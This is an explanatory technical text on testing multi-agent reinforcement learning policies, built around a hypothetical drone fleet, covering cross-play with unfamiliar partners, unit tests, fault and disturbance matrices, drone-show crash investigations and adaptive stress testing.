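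Another company will write its own training code, so changing only the seed could be too easy a test. Wolski and colleagues checked this for Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game. They wrote 22 versions of the training code, varying details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight policies with each. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough with their training partners. Pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. For this game and method, a new seed was therefore about as hard a test as new code. Discarding the weak versions makes sense when comparing methods, but the drone company can't discard another operator's weak drones.

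All 11 versions also used the same training method, but rival companies may use different ones. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a harder test called held-out cross-play, which pairs a policy with partners trained by other methods.

### From Melting Pot to unit tests

Cross-play usually involves two agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, which extended the idea to groups of up to 16. Developers train a "focal population" in a simulated world, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. In the test, a "background population" that the developers never had access to takes some of the places in the same world. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

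Leibo and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents, as when the ten drones meet two from another company. Visitor mode reverses the proportions. A universalisation test replaces all the agents with copies of one focal agent, which reveals agents that rely on others to do part of the work.

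One study trained agents in 21 worlds and tested them in about 85 scenarios. Some agents with high training scores did poorly in the tests. In two of the worlds, agents trained on the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained on their own reward, but their scores were closer to those of random agents when they were tested with unfamiliar agents. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so selfish ones could exploit them. The hypothetical drone fleet also trains on a shared reward, and may be just as unprepared for a rival's drone that never gives way.

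Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background agents' return as well, to see whether the newcomers harm them. The drone evaluator could do this by counting near misses between other operators' aircraft with and without the fleet present.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. A later contest tested entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperation. The organisers reported that the winner used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular worlds. Testing with unfamiliar partners is useful only if success depends on dealing with them, so the drone evaluator should report results from close encounters separately from results in nearly empty sky.

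Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, took a different approach and borrowed unit testing from software engineering. A unit test puts the agent in a specific situation where the right response is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent gives it. They wrote tests for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and varied the starting positions in each. Some of the tests translate easily to drones:

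| Situation in Overcooked | Correct response | Invented equivalent for the drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The partner stands still | take over the partner's tasks | go around a drone that hovers in the corridor after a fault |
| The agent blocks the partner's path | move out of the way | clear the route of an approaching helicopter |
| Both hold the same object, but the partner is closer to using it | put the object down | let the drone nearest the landing pad land first |
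| The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | play as normal | keep delivering when parked drones fill half the pads |

None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A planning program they designed by hand scored 86% on tests of unusual states and 95% on tests of partner behaviour, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

The tests also showed an improvement that average reward did not. When Knott and colleagues trained agents on episodes that began from situations in recorded human games, test scores rose, but average reward with 20 held-out partners stayed the same or fell. Even a perfect test score wouldn't prove an agent safe, because the tests cover only situations that someone thought of.

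### Tests with people and models of people

Testing with real people is the most realistic way to evaluate a system that has to work around them, but testing with enough of them is expensive. Knott and colleagues tried it and found that people's behaviour varied so much that learning anything about robustness would have required huge samples. Small trials are especially likely to miss rare reactions. If one pilot in 1,000 turns towards a drone instead of away from it, a trial with 50 pilots has about a 5% chance of including such a pilot, but a service whose drones encounter 10,000 pilots will encounter about ten.

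Researchers therefore often use a learned human model. The simplest kind, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. The network can make serious errors in situations missing from the recordings, and one error can lead to more unfamiliar situations. Knott and colleagues had only about 30 recorded games for each of their kitchens.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data. The team trained models of Hanabi players on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. They began with behaviour cloning and then improved the models through self-play, minimising

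(1 − λ) × the usual training loss + λ × the distance from the cloned policy

The second term keeps the model close to human play, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly. The resulting players performed better than players trained by imitation alone. The team keeps them on a private server, where researchers can play 1,000 games with them after registering an evaluation in advance. This makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

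Even this much data represents only some people, because all the games follow one community's family of conventions. The challenge also has just two models for each number of players. These models can respond to what happens during a game, but they don't change from one game to the next. Knott and colleagues note that human behaviour often changes in response to a new system. For example, a supervisor who has watched the drones avoid 500 helicopters may stop checking whether they avoid the next one. The drone company could test with a model of its supervisors for thousands of simulated hours, but real supervisors should repeat the encounters in which the model's actions affected the outcome most.

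### A self-play driver in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies with eight kinds of traffic, using the random and difficult Waymo scenes described earlier:

- IDM cars follow their lane and adjust their speed to the car in front.
- PPO cars use a policy trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road.
- SMART cars use a network trained to imitate recorded drivers.
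- Replayed cars repeat their recorded paths and react to nothing.
- Aggressive, normal and cautious cars share another self-play network, which takes the weights of its reward terms as an input. The aggressive setting allows 45 metres per second and has a low penalty for collisions. The cautious setting penalises speeds above 10 metres per second and being less than eight seconds from hitting the car in front.
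- The last kind of traffic mixes these three styles.

They compared five planners. Three are the IDM, PPO and SMART policies themselves. The fourth, PDM, generates 15 candidate paths from simple rules and picks the best. The fifth is a hybrid that uses PDM unless all of PDM's candidates score zero, in which case it chooses among the PPO policy's eight most likely actions.

A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping. Each cell below gives the average score out of 100 on the difficult scenes, then the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision.

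| Other traffic | IDM | PDM | PPO | SMART | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDM | 15; 1.7% | 24; 1.7% | 45; 4.0% | 28; 14.3% | 57; 0.8% |
| PPO | 21; 1.5% | 29; 0.9% | 59; 0.5% | 34; 3.5% | 74; 0.3% |
| SMART | 16; 1.5% | 30; 1.0% | 47; 4.6% | 37; 4.3% | 63; 2.3% |
| Replayed | 12; 3.6% | 21; 3.1% | 37; 21.2% | 38; 8.7% | 52; 11.5% |
| Aggressive | 11; 6.9% | 21; 3.4% | 46; 3.6% | 24; 17.9% | 53; 1.9% |
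| Normal | 8; 7.1% | 14; 4.4% | 43; 5.0% | 19; 22.9% | 47; 2.8% |
| Cautious | 5; 11.1% | 8; 6.9% | 40; 5.1% | 10; 35.7% | 39; 3.6% |
| Mixture | 8; 8.6% | 13; 5.8% | 43; 5.0% | 15; 26.7% | 45; 2.6% |

The PPO and hybrid scores are averages over three training runs. The collision rates for both seem to come from a single run, because the scores published beside those rates differ slightly from the averages.

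The PPO planner caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when the other cars also used it, 4.0% with IDM traffic and 21.2% with replayed traffic. Part of the increase with replayed traffic occurs because replayed cars can't brake to avoid a collision, so the IDM result is better evidence that the policy had adapted to its training partners. The random scenes showed the same pattern, with rates of 0.3%, 1.4% and 9.5%.

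Cautious traffic can be harder for planners to handle. The IDM, PDM and SMART planners all had their highest collision rates with cautious cars. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART has a poor model of drivers who give way.

More training did not solve the problem. The team trained PPO policies for 100 billion agent steps and tested them at intervals. With the simple reward, the collision rate stayed near zero in PPO traffic but was about ten times as high in IDM traffic and showed no steady improvement there. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, led to an even larger gap.

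This is good evidence against relying on scale alone, but not against self-play in general. Distelzweig and colleagues say GigaFlow, the earlier self-play system, produced robust policies by varying the reward weights during 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their own policy with varied weights, in its normal setting, caused collisions in 3.7% of the difficult scenes with IDM traffic, only slightly fewer than the ordinary PPO planner's 4.0%. Varying the rewards may therefore work only with much more training.

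### Two companies' drones in one airspace

*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the invented fleet. It simulates two delivery companies, each with ten drones, over a suburb of Dallas, Texas. The drones fly four fixed routes that merge in pairs and then cross, and they avoid one another only by changing speed. Drones with the stronger equipment can fly at up to 45 metres per second and detect others at 1,000 metres, compared with 30 metres per second and 750 metres for those with the weaker equipment. When two drones come within 100 metres of each other, the simulator counts a near mid-air collision and removes both.

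In a study by Sharifi and colleagues, each company trains its own policy on its own drones' experience. The researchers compared these policies with a rule-based controller that they had improved to make it a strong baseline. They trained the policies with five seeds and then ran 300 test episodes. The counts of near misses within and between fleets don't always add up to the published total.

| Company A | Company B | Near misses per episode | Within a fleet | Between fleets | Missions completed |
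| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rules, strong | rules, weak | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 92.65% |
| learned, strong | learned, weak | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 97.75% |
| learned, strong | rules, weak | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 99.9% |
| rules, strong | rules, strong | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 97.1% |
| learned, strong | learned, strong | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 98.95% |
| learned, strong | rules, strong | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 99.5% |

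Two learned policies had 71% fewer near misses than two rule-based ones when the fleets had different equipment, and 43% fewer when both had the strong equipment. Most of the improvement was within each fleet. Between fleets, near misses fell from 0.25 to 0.15 with different equipment and only from 0.30 to 0.26 with equal equipment. The learned fleets also flew more slowly, which may account for some of the added safety. With equal equipment, their missions took about 7.5 minutes, compared with 5 for the rule-based fleets.

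The success rates make the system look safer than the near-miss counts do. Although 97.75% of missions succeed, there are 0.22 near misses per episode, or about 1.1 per hour, since an episode lasts about 12 minutes. The figures for equal equipment are also hard to reconcile. If each near miss removes two drones, 0.30 near misses per episode should leave about 97% of missions complete, but the reported rate is 98.95%.

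The learned policies had already trained with every partner they were tested with. The two companies kept their policies private but trained them in the same simulated airspace, so each policy could adapt to the other, for example by learning which company's drones go first at a merge. When one company used the rule-based controller, the other company's learned policy had also trained with that controller. The results show that separately owned policies can learn to share airspace, but not that they could do so with a partner they had not trained with.

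Sharifi and colleagues could test this without further training. They used five seeds, so they have five policies for each company. Pairing every company A policy with every company B policy would give a 5 × 5 matrix, in which 20 of the 25 pairings would be between policies that were not trained together. They report no results for such pairings.

### Choosing the test population

The drone company can't test with aircraft that nobody has built yet. Dizdarević and colleagues describe two ways to choose test partners when the future ones are unknown. One is to use a varied set of competent policies, so that no single convention is favoured. The other is to use a group that matters in its own right, such as people. The drone company needs both, so its list might include its previous policy, policies trained with other seeds and methods, a rule-based controller, models of helicopter pilots,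 and drones that hover or don't give way. Each should make up a minority of the traffic in some tests and a majority in others.

As with held-out scenarios, the evaluator should keep some partners hidden until the company has frozen the policy. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) takes this approach with AI coding agents that write game-playing policies. Each agent is told to write a policy that will work with independently written partners, but it can only test the policy with copies of itself. The cross-play scores come after many separate runs have finished.

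The number of episodes per partner matters as much as the number of partners. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a policy plays ten episodes with each of 12 held-out partners, five in each role. Swapping roles is sensible because the two players may see different things. But if one partner causes a failure in 5% of episodes, ten episodes with that partner will include no failures about 60% of the time.

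An average over partners can also favour a system that does much worse with one kind of partner. Across the eight kinds of traffic in the driving benchmark, the hybrid planner caused collisions in an average of 3.2% of difficult scenes, and PDM in 3.4%. But the hybrid's worst rate was 11.5%, with replayed traffic, while PDM's was 6.9%, with cautious cars. PDM reached far fewer of its goals, however, so neither planner is clearly better.

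The drone claim has the same weakness. Suppose the fleet has 0.1 near misses per 1,000 hours with each of nine partner types and 8 with the tenth. The unweighted average is 0.89, so the fleet passes. If the tenth type grows to half of the traffic, the rate rises to about 4. The evaluator should therefore report the rate for each pairing separately, weight the overall rate by how often each partner type flies in the sector, and recalculate it for plausible changes in that mix.

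The worst result among many partners is partly bad luck. If 20 partners each cause a failure in 1% of episodes and the evaluator runs 100 episodes with each, there is about a 31% chance that at least one partner shows four or more failures. The evaluator can check whether the problem is real by running new episodes with the worst partner. If it is, the company can retrain the policy, agree on a right-of-way rule with the other operator, or exclude that operator's drones from the operating domain.

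The partners should also behave in ways that are plausible in real use. Knott and colleagues point out that an unrestricted partner in Overcooked could block the serving counter, which would make any agent fail. Opponents trained to cause failures therefore need limits on what they may do. Scenarios in which an attacker controls drones need separate tests.

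## Testing under noise, faults and attack

A fleet that copes with unfamiliar traffic can still fail when a sensor drifts, a motor weakens or someone jams its radios. The drone company's claim covers winds of up to 10 metres per second and one failed radio, so the evaluator has to test both, along with any other fault likely in service.

### A matrix of disturbances

Five choices define each test: what the evaluator disturbs, how many drones it affects, how strongly, for how long, and whether it starts at a random moment or the worst one. For the invented fleet, the matrix might look like this:

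| What the evaluator disturbs | Drones affected | Strength | Duration | Worst moment to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | one, five or all ten | position wrong by 2, 5 or 15 metres, or missing | 5 seconds to 5 minutes | two drones are nearing the same crossing |
| Actions | one, two or five | motors give 90%, 70% or 50% of the commanded thrust | until landing | the drone is climbing over a neighbour |
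| Messages | one, five or all ten | 10%, 30% or 100% lost, or half a second late | 1 second to 5 minutes | a neighbour has just changed course |
| Dynamics | all ten | gusts of 5, 10 or 15 metres per second | 10 seconds to an hour | several drones are queuing to land |
| Loss of an agent | one, two or three | the drone hovers, drifts or falls | until the end of the episode | the drone is in the busiest corridor |

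Testing every combination of five kinds of disturbance, three settings each for number, strength and duration, and two settings for timing takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 tests. The pairwise lists described earlier can reduce the number of tests.

Regulators already require some of these tests. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (Federal Register, 2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, a drone that can carry cargo, require a test showing that no probable failure makes the drone lose control or leave its permitted area. The failures must include at least propulsion, the command link, GPS, the control station, and flight controls with a single point of failure. This list is a sensible minimum for the test matrix, but the rule concerns one aircraft. Passing the GPS test with each of ten drones alone would not show what happens when all ten lose GPS together.

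Tests of communication should cover at least lost messages and wrong ones, because wrong information can do harm where missing information does none. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated four agents on a small grid, with a coordinator sending each one its next waypoint. The agents reached 96.7% of waypoints with perfect communication, 65.8% with a delay of 500 milliseconds, 10.0% when 80% of messages were lost, and 2.5% when their information went 20 steps without an update. In another task, the agents combined their sightings of objects. Losing messages did not reduce their accuracy, but outdated or conflicting messages cut it from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100, because each false sighting spread to the whole team.

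Those agents followed fixed rules and had no other way to find out where to go, so a trained drone with its own sensors should lose less performance. The most severe settings are also harsher than is usual for real wireless links between robots, for which Bansal and Gangwani cite losses of 5–30% and delays of 50–500 milliseconds.

The length of a communication outage matters as much as the share of messages lost. If a drone is sent one message a second and has an independent 30% chance of losing each, the chance that it misses any particular ten in a row is about six in a million. But a drone that spends ten seconds behind a tower misses all ten. An evaluator who only drops messages independently at random will almost never test that case.

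### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a system performs while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Li and colleagues complain that MARL researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and define them separately:

J_robust(π) = average over u and s₀ of E[Σ γᵗrₜ], starting at s₀ with u acting

J_resilience(π) = average over u and sᵤ of E[Σ γᵗrₜ], starting at sᵤ with u removed

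Here π is the frozen joint policy, u is a disturbance drawn from a chosen set, s₀ is an ordinary starting state, and sᵤ is a state the system is in after the disturbance. As before, rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount.

Suppose the ten drones lose their satellite position signals for 30 seconds and fall back on their motion sensors. Each drone's position estimate drifts by up to half a metre per second, or 15 metres by the end. Two drones' estimates can drift in opposite directions, so their estimated positions must be 45 metres apart to guarantee a real separation of 15 metres. Wind that pushes all ten the same way hardly changes their spacing, so the evaluator has to simulate individual sensor errors as well as shared ones.

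Under policy A, every drone hovers until the signal returns. Under policy B, the drones continue slowly along their routes. The evaluator simulates 1,000 outages with each policy and gets these invented results:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses during the 30 seconds | 4 | 12 |
| Near misses in the next five minutes | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 13 |
| Typical time to restore normal spacing | 140 seconds | 20 seconds |

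Policy A is more robust but less resilient than policy B. When the signal returns, policy A's drones all set off at once and crowd the same crossings. Policy B has fewer near misses overall, but an evaluator who stopped the test when the outage ended would choose policy A.

Applying the formulas to whole episodes would probably hide this difference. Thirty seconds is only 0.8% of an hour, so the return would barely change. It makes more sense to count safety events separately during and after the outage. The second count must also include any drones lost during the outage. Otherwise, a policy that crashes five drones and then flies the other five perfectly will seem to have recovered well.

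Li and colleagues give two examples with pairs of simulated quadrotors. In the first, noise in the observations kept pushing the quadrotors off their goals, but they reached the goals when they started from a disturbed state without further noise. In the second, the quadrotors coped with extra obstacles but struggled when they started close to the goal in a state left by the disturbance. One accelerated too fast and overshot, and neither could then settle. The team suggests that the situation resembled ones from training but needed a slightly different response.

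### What 82,620 experiments found

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced MARLSafe, which they describe as the first robustness testing framework for cooperative MARL. It tests disturbances to states, actions and rewards. On SMAC, many leading algorithms had low robustness to all three. A frozen policy no longer uses the reward, so the state and action tests matter most for a deployment decision.

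Li and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 18 tasks in four environments: six for robot hands, six for quadrotors, three for traffic and three for grid voltage. They trained agents with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a method related to MAPPO for agents that differ from one another.

Twelve of the 13 disturbances affected observations or actions. The team disturbed both with random noise, with changes chosen to do the most harm at each step, and with changes made by a second learning system trained to do the most harm over time. They applied each type either weakly to all agents (strength 0.1) or more strongly to a single agent (strength 0.2). The thirteenth disturbance changed the environment, such as the size of obstacles, and the team reported the worst of 50 episodes.

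They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Changing one at a time gave 34 configurations. They tested each policy once undisturbed, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, which makes 27 settings. The total is

5 seeds × 27 test settings × 18 tasks × 34 configurations = 82,620 experiments

The same calculation gives 3,060 trained joint policies for these experiments, with five seeds per task and configuration. The study is therefore good evidence about general tendencies but much weaker evidence about any one task.

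Policies that did well undisturbed also tended to do well under mild disturbances. This link weakened roughly linearly as disturbances reduced performance more (a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). Robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other under severe disturbances. For the drone company, a high return in calm simulated weather is some evidence that a policy will handle a light breeze, but weak evidence that it will cope with losing its position signal.

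Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness to another. A policy could withstand noisy actions but fail with noisy observations, or withstand a small disturbance to every agent but fail with a large disturbance to one. MADDPG did better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues think MADDPG handles disturbed actions better because it adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training.

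The paper describes the different kinds of disturbance as "uncorrelated", which is a little too strong. Its statistical tests show only that results correlate less across kinds than within them. The evidence is also stronger for the kind of disturbance (p < 0.001) than for the number of agents it affects (p < 0.05). Still, the evaluator can't skip one row of the matrix just because the fleet passed another.

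Two common tuning choices, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) and PopArt, reduced undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience on average in these environments. GAE is a standard way to estimate how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets during training. In further tests on older benchmarks, however, both worked well in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots, and made little difference in MPE and SMAC. A developer should therefore test these settings on the task at hand rather than switch them off by default.

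Parameter sharing also hurt on average, but that average includes traffic signals and voltage controllers that each need a different strategy. In a follow-up analysis, sharing helped when the agents were alike. The ten drones are identical, so the study is no reason for the company to abandon its shared policy.

Three changes helped: a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, the Leaky ReLU activation function, and early stopping. Early stopping here meant saving the version of the policy with the highest combined score for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience. That version can't score worse than the final one on the same measure, so this selection method guarantees some of the improvement.

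The same problem affects the study's headline gains. With the best settings for each task, undisturbed performance rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%, but the team chose those settings using the same scores it reported. A more independent check used ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness. Settings chosen without ERNIE raised its robustness by 66% and its resilience by 83%, though the check used the same environments. The drone company can also tune its policy this way, provided that the evaluator reserves some disturbances for the final test.

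### Why reward is a poor safety monitor

All of these results are calculated from rewards, so they can't show how many agents crashed or how badly. A drop in robustness could mean that quadrotors arrived late or that they hit each other. The results that combine tasks also use rewards rescaled to a common range, so they have no physical unit.

Some of the "environment" disturbances change how the simulator scores an episode. They include changes to the reward terms for hitting another quadrotor or an obstacle in the quadrotor tests, and to the upper and lower voltage limits in the grid tests. The score can therefore change even if the machines physically do the same thing.

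In the example with extra obstacles, the quadrotors reached their goal with "minor collisions", which Li and colleagues count as a degree of robustness. That is reasonable as a measure of whether the agents finish the task, but for drones above a street, any collision is a safety event.

Some attacks raise a team's safety cost without lowering its reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that disturbing the observations of a few agents can be enough to do this. An operator who watches only the reward would not see that the danger had increased.

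Even without an attacker, ordinary variation can hide a problem. Suppose the drone fleet earns about 600 points an hour, with a standard deviation of 80, and loses 50 points for each near miss. If near misses rise from one per 1,000 hours to one per hour, the average return falls by only about 50 points. This drop is less than one standard deviation, so the return in a typical hour still looks normal even though near misses are a thousand times as frequent.

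The company should instead monitor distances between aircraft, how often the safety filter intervenes, and how far each drone is from its planned route. At least some of this information should come from equipment that the policy doesn't use, such as ground radar. If the monitor relies on the same false positions as the drones, it will calculate that they are safely apart.

### When one cause disables many drones

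On 25 May 2026, a drone light show over Sydney Harbour lost 89 drones, according to Australia's transport accident investigator, ATSB (2026). About 1,000 drones were in the air, and 83 of the 89 fell into the harbour, according to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026). The other six came down on nearby ground and structures. Nobody was hurt.

The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unexpected change in radio conditions after take-off, which it said made some drones' positions less accurate (quoted in Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour*, 2026). This explanation is provisional. The ATSB listed its own report as pending, with completion expected in the last quarter of 2026.

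The accident is relevant to MARL because a fleet controlled by learned policies can also depend on radio signals for positioning. One disturbance to those signals can affect many drones at once, which engineers call a common-cause fault. But nothing in these accounts suggests that learning was involved, so the accident is not evidence about MARL policies.

The ATSB has finished investigating a larger loss, at Docklands in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. Its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), describes 500 drones flying through pre-programmed, timed waypoints, about 1.5 metres apart at the closest, with no sensors for avoiding one another. The crew measured winds of up to 14 knots at ground level, below the drones' limit of 15.6 knots (8 metres per second), but the wind over the water was more than twice that limit.

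Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones had errors, and another 78 were out of position within the next 30 seconds. The count passed 400 within two minutes of the launch command, and 427 drones eventually fell into the harbour. The control screen showed the wind speed, but the pilots did not know this, and the software had no wind-speed alarm.

The fallback procedures were better suited to single failures than to many at once. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, and now faced up to ten. Commanding one drone to return to the launch site was a normal response, but commanding all 500 to return would probably have caused collisions. The drone company should therefore test its fallback with all ten drones using it at once, and its human supervisor with ten simultaneous alarms.

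A rough calculation shows how much common causes matter. Suppose each of the ten drones loses its position signal for 30 seconds once in 1,000 hours. If the losses are independent, two will overlap about once in 1.3 million hours of fleet operation. But if one in ten of each drone's losses comes from interference across the whole sector, all ten drones will lose their positions together once in 10,000 hours. That is more than 100 times as often as the independent overlap of two.

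Extra layers of protection help less if they depend on the same signal. In the hypothetical drone fleet, the collision-avoidance filter uses the drones' reported positions, so interference can disable the filter just as the policy starts to make mistakes. An evaluator who measures the failure rates of the policy and the filter separately and then multiplies them will greatly underestimate the risk.

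Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that safety depends both on preventing faults like these and on how aircraft respond once something has failed, for example whether they can find a safe place to land. The evaluator can test this by cutting all ten position signals over a crowded street and recording where each drone comes down.

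### Random faults, worst cases and realistic limits

Simulating faults that start at random times shows what usually happens, but most of these faults start when nothing dangerous is going on. Suppose a five-second radio outage matters only when two drones are about to cross, which is 2% of the time, and half of the outages at those moments cause a near miss. Then only one random outage in 100 causes a near miss, and an evaluator who simulates 50 random outages has about a 60% chance of seeing no near misses.

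Starting every outage at the worst moment finds the weakness quickly, but a 50% failure rate exaggerates the everyday risk. If outages occur once in 100 hours, the expected rate is

0.01 outages per hour × 0.02 at a dangerous moment × 0.5 = 0.1 near misses per 1,000 hours

That is a tenth of the limit in the company's claim. The calculation assumes that outages are no more likely at dangerous moments than at other times. If radios fail more often when drones crowd together and compete for the same channel, the 2% is too low, so the evaluator should check the flight logs to see how close the drones were when each outage began.

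Passing a worst-case test is stronger evidence than passing a random one, because a random test may miss the moments when a disturbance would cause a failure. Failing a worst-case test is harder to interpret, because some worst-case disturbances could only come from an attacker who knows the policy and can alter exact numbers inside it. A failure under ordinary random noise is plainly a problem. Search algorithms can look for vulnerable moments automatically, but the evaluator still has to decide which disturbances they may use.

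Unlike random faults, deliberate attacks can be timed. An attacker who can watch the drones can wait until they are crossing, so multiplying by the 2% of time when they cross would understate the risk. For these tests, the evaluator should restrict the simulated attacker to what a real one could plausibly reach, such as the radio channel but not the software on board, and then assume the worst timing within that limit.

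The limits for accidental faults should come from fault records. Li and colleagues used strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, which allow fair comparisons between methods but don't correspond to particular faults. For a random disturbance to actions, 0.1 means that an agent has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random. A drone that acts once a second would usually act normally again a second later, whereas a damaged motor stays damaged until the drone lands.

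Suppose the company collects records of 400 position losses from its own logs and those of other operators. Half lasted less than 2 seconds, 99% lasted less than 25, and the longest lasted 31. The evaluator could test outages of 2, 25 and 60 seconds. The two shorter ones represent typical and rare faults, and their results can be included in the overall near-miss rate, weighted by how often such outages occur. The 60-second outage is longer than any in the records, so it belongs in a separate test of whether the drones still land safely.

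The records also need to show how many drones each fault affected. If the evaluator takes 400 entries from 400 separate maintenance reports, a single jamming incident that hit ten drones may appear as ten unrelated faults. The evaluator would find such incidents by matching the entries by time and place.

Testing must continue beyond the limits in the claim, because the fleet may cross them without anyone noticing. At Docklands, the published wind limit was 8 metres per second and the fleet flew into more than twice that. The drone company's limit is 10 metres per second, so the evaluator should also simulate 12, 15 and 20. The drones must detect that these winds are too strong and land without hitting one another, but they don't have to deliver parcels.

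## Searching for failures

A test matrix covers only the disturbances that the evaluator thought of. To find combinations the evaluator missed, search algorithms use the results of each simulation to bring later ones closer to failure. A good search can find failures that random testing would almost never reach, but the number it finds is poor evidence of how often the system fails in service.

### Why random testing wastes runs

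Suppose two of the invented drones have a near miss only if strong gusts hit them in five consecutive seconds, and each second has an independent 10% chance of a strong gust. The chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, so an evaluator who simulates 10,000 random encounters has about a 90% chance of seeing no near miss. Some of those runs will include three or four strong gusts in a row, but random testing doesn't use them to choose later runs.

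A search can build on partial success. Suppose drones collide only after five specific gusts, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring. Random sampling would take about 100,000 tries to produce all five. But if each gust pushes the drones a few metres closer together, the algorithm can keep the first gust, look for the second, and so on. Each gust takes about ten tries to find, so finding all five takes about 50. Real searches are less efficient because disturbances interact, and the first step towards a failure may look harmless.

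### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find failures in the system under test. That system stays frozen while a second learner controls disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors and other traffic, and earns reward for causing a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in detail.

With no limits, this learner could nearly always succeed. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving policy can prevent the crash. The method therefore looks for the most likely failure:

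maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), provided that s_T is a failure

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the state of the simulation, T is the final step, and p is how likely the disturbance is in that state. The evaluator has to supply p from recorded data or expert judgement.

The learner's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is higher for likelier disturbances. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.
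- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses d points, where d measures how far the system was from failing.

Here are three invented paths for a pair of drones, with a bonus of 100 and d in metres outside the near-miss distance:

| Path | Probability of each disturbance | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
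| A: ordinary gust, failed radio, ordinary gust | 0.5, 0.01, 0.5 | −6.0 | near miss, +100 | 94.0 |
| B: three strong gusts | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −9.0 | near miss, +100 | 91.0 |
| C: three ordinary gusts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.1 | 40 metres outside, −40 | −42.1 |

The search selects A, which is 20 times as likely as B. If the bonus is too small, the search can return a harmless flight instead. For example, with no bonus and path C only 2 metres outside the near-miss distance, C would score −4.1 and beat A's −6.0.

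All failures earn the same bonus, so a near miss between two drones counts as much as a collision among ten. The drone company should run separate searches for its most serious events.

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. At each branching point, the algorithm favours disturbances that led to high rewards and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update its reward estimates. Because possible disturbances are practically unlimited, it adds new ones slowly. With the study's settings, it can try about 25 different disturbances in 100 visits to a branching point.

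The learner doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, which helps when a supplier delivers software that nobody can look inside. The learner chooses a seed for the random number generator at each step, and the simulator turns the seed into a disturbance. Anyone with the list of seeds can replay the failure exactly.

A tree search starts from one initial situation, so covering many situations takes many searches. Koren and Kochenderfer (*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2019) instead trained one recurrent network to look for collisions between a car and a pedestrian across a range of starting positions and speeds. For the drones, a similar network could learn to look for failures in many traffic layouts without a new search for each.

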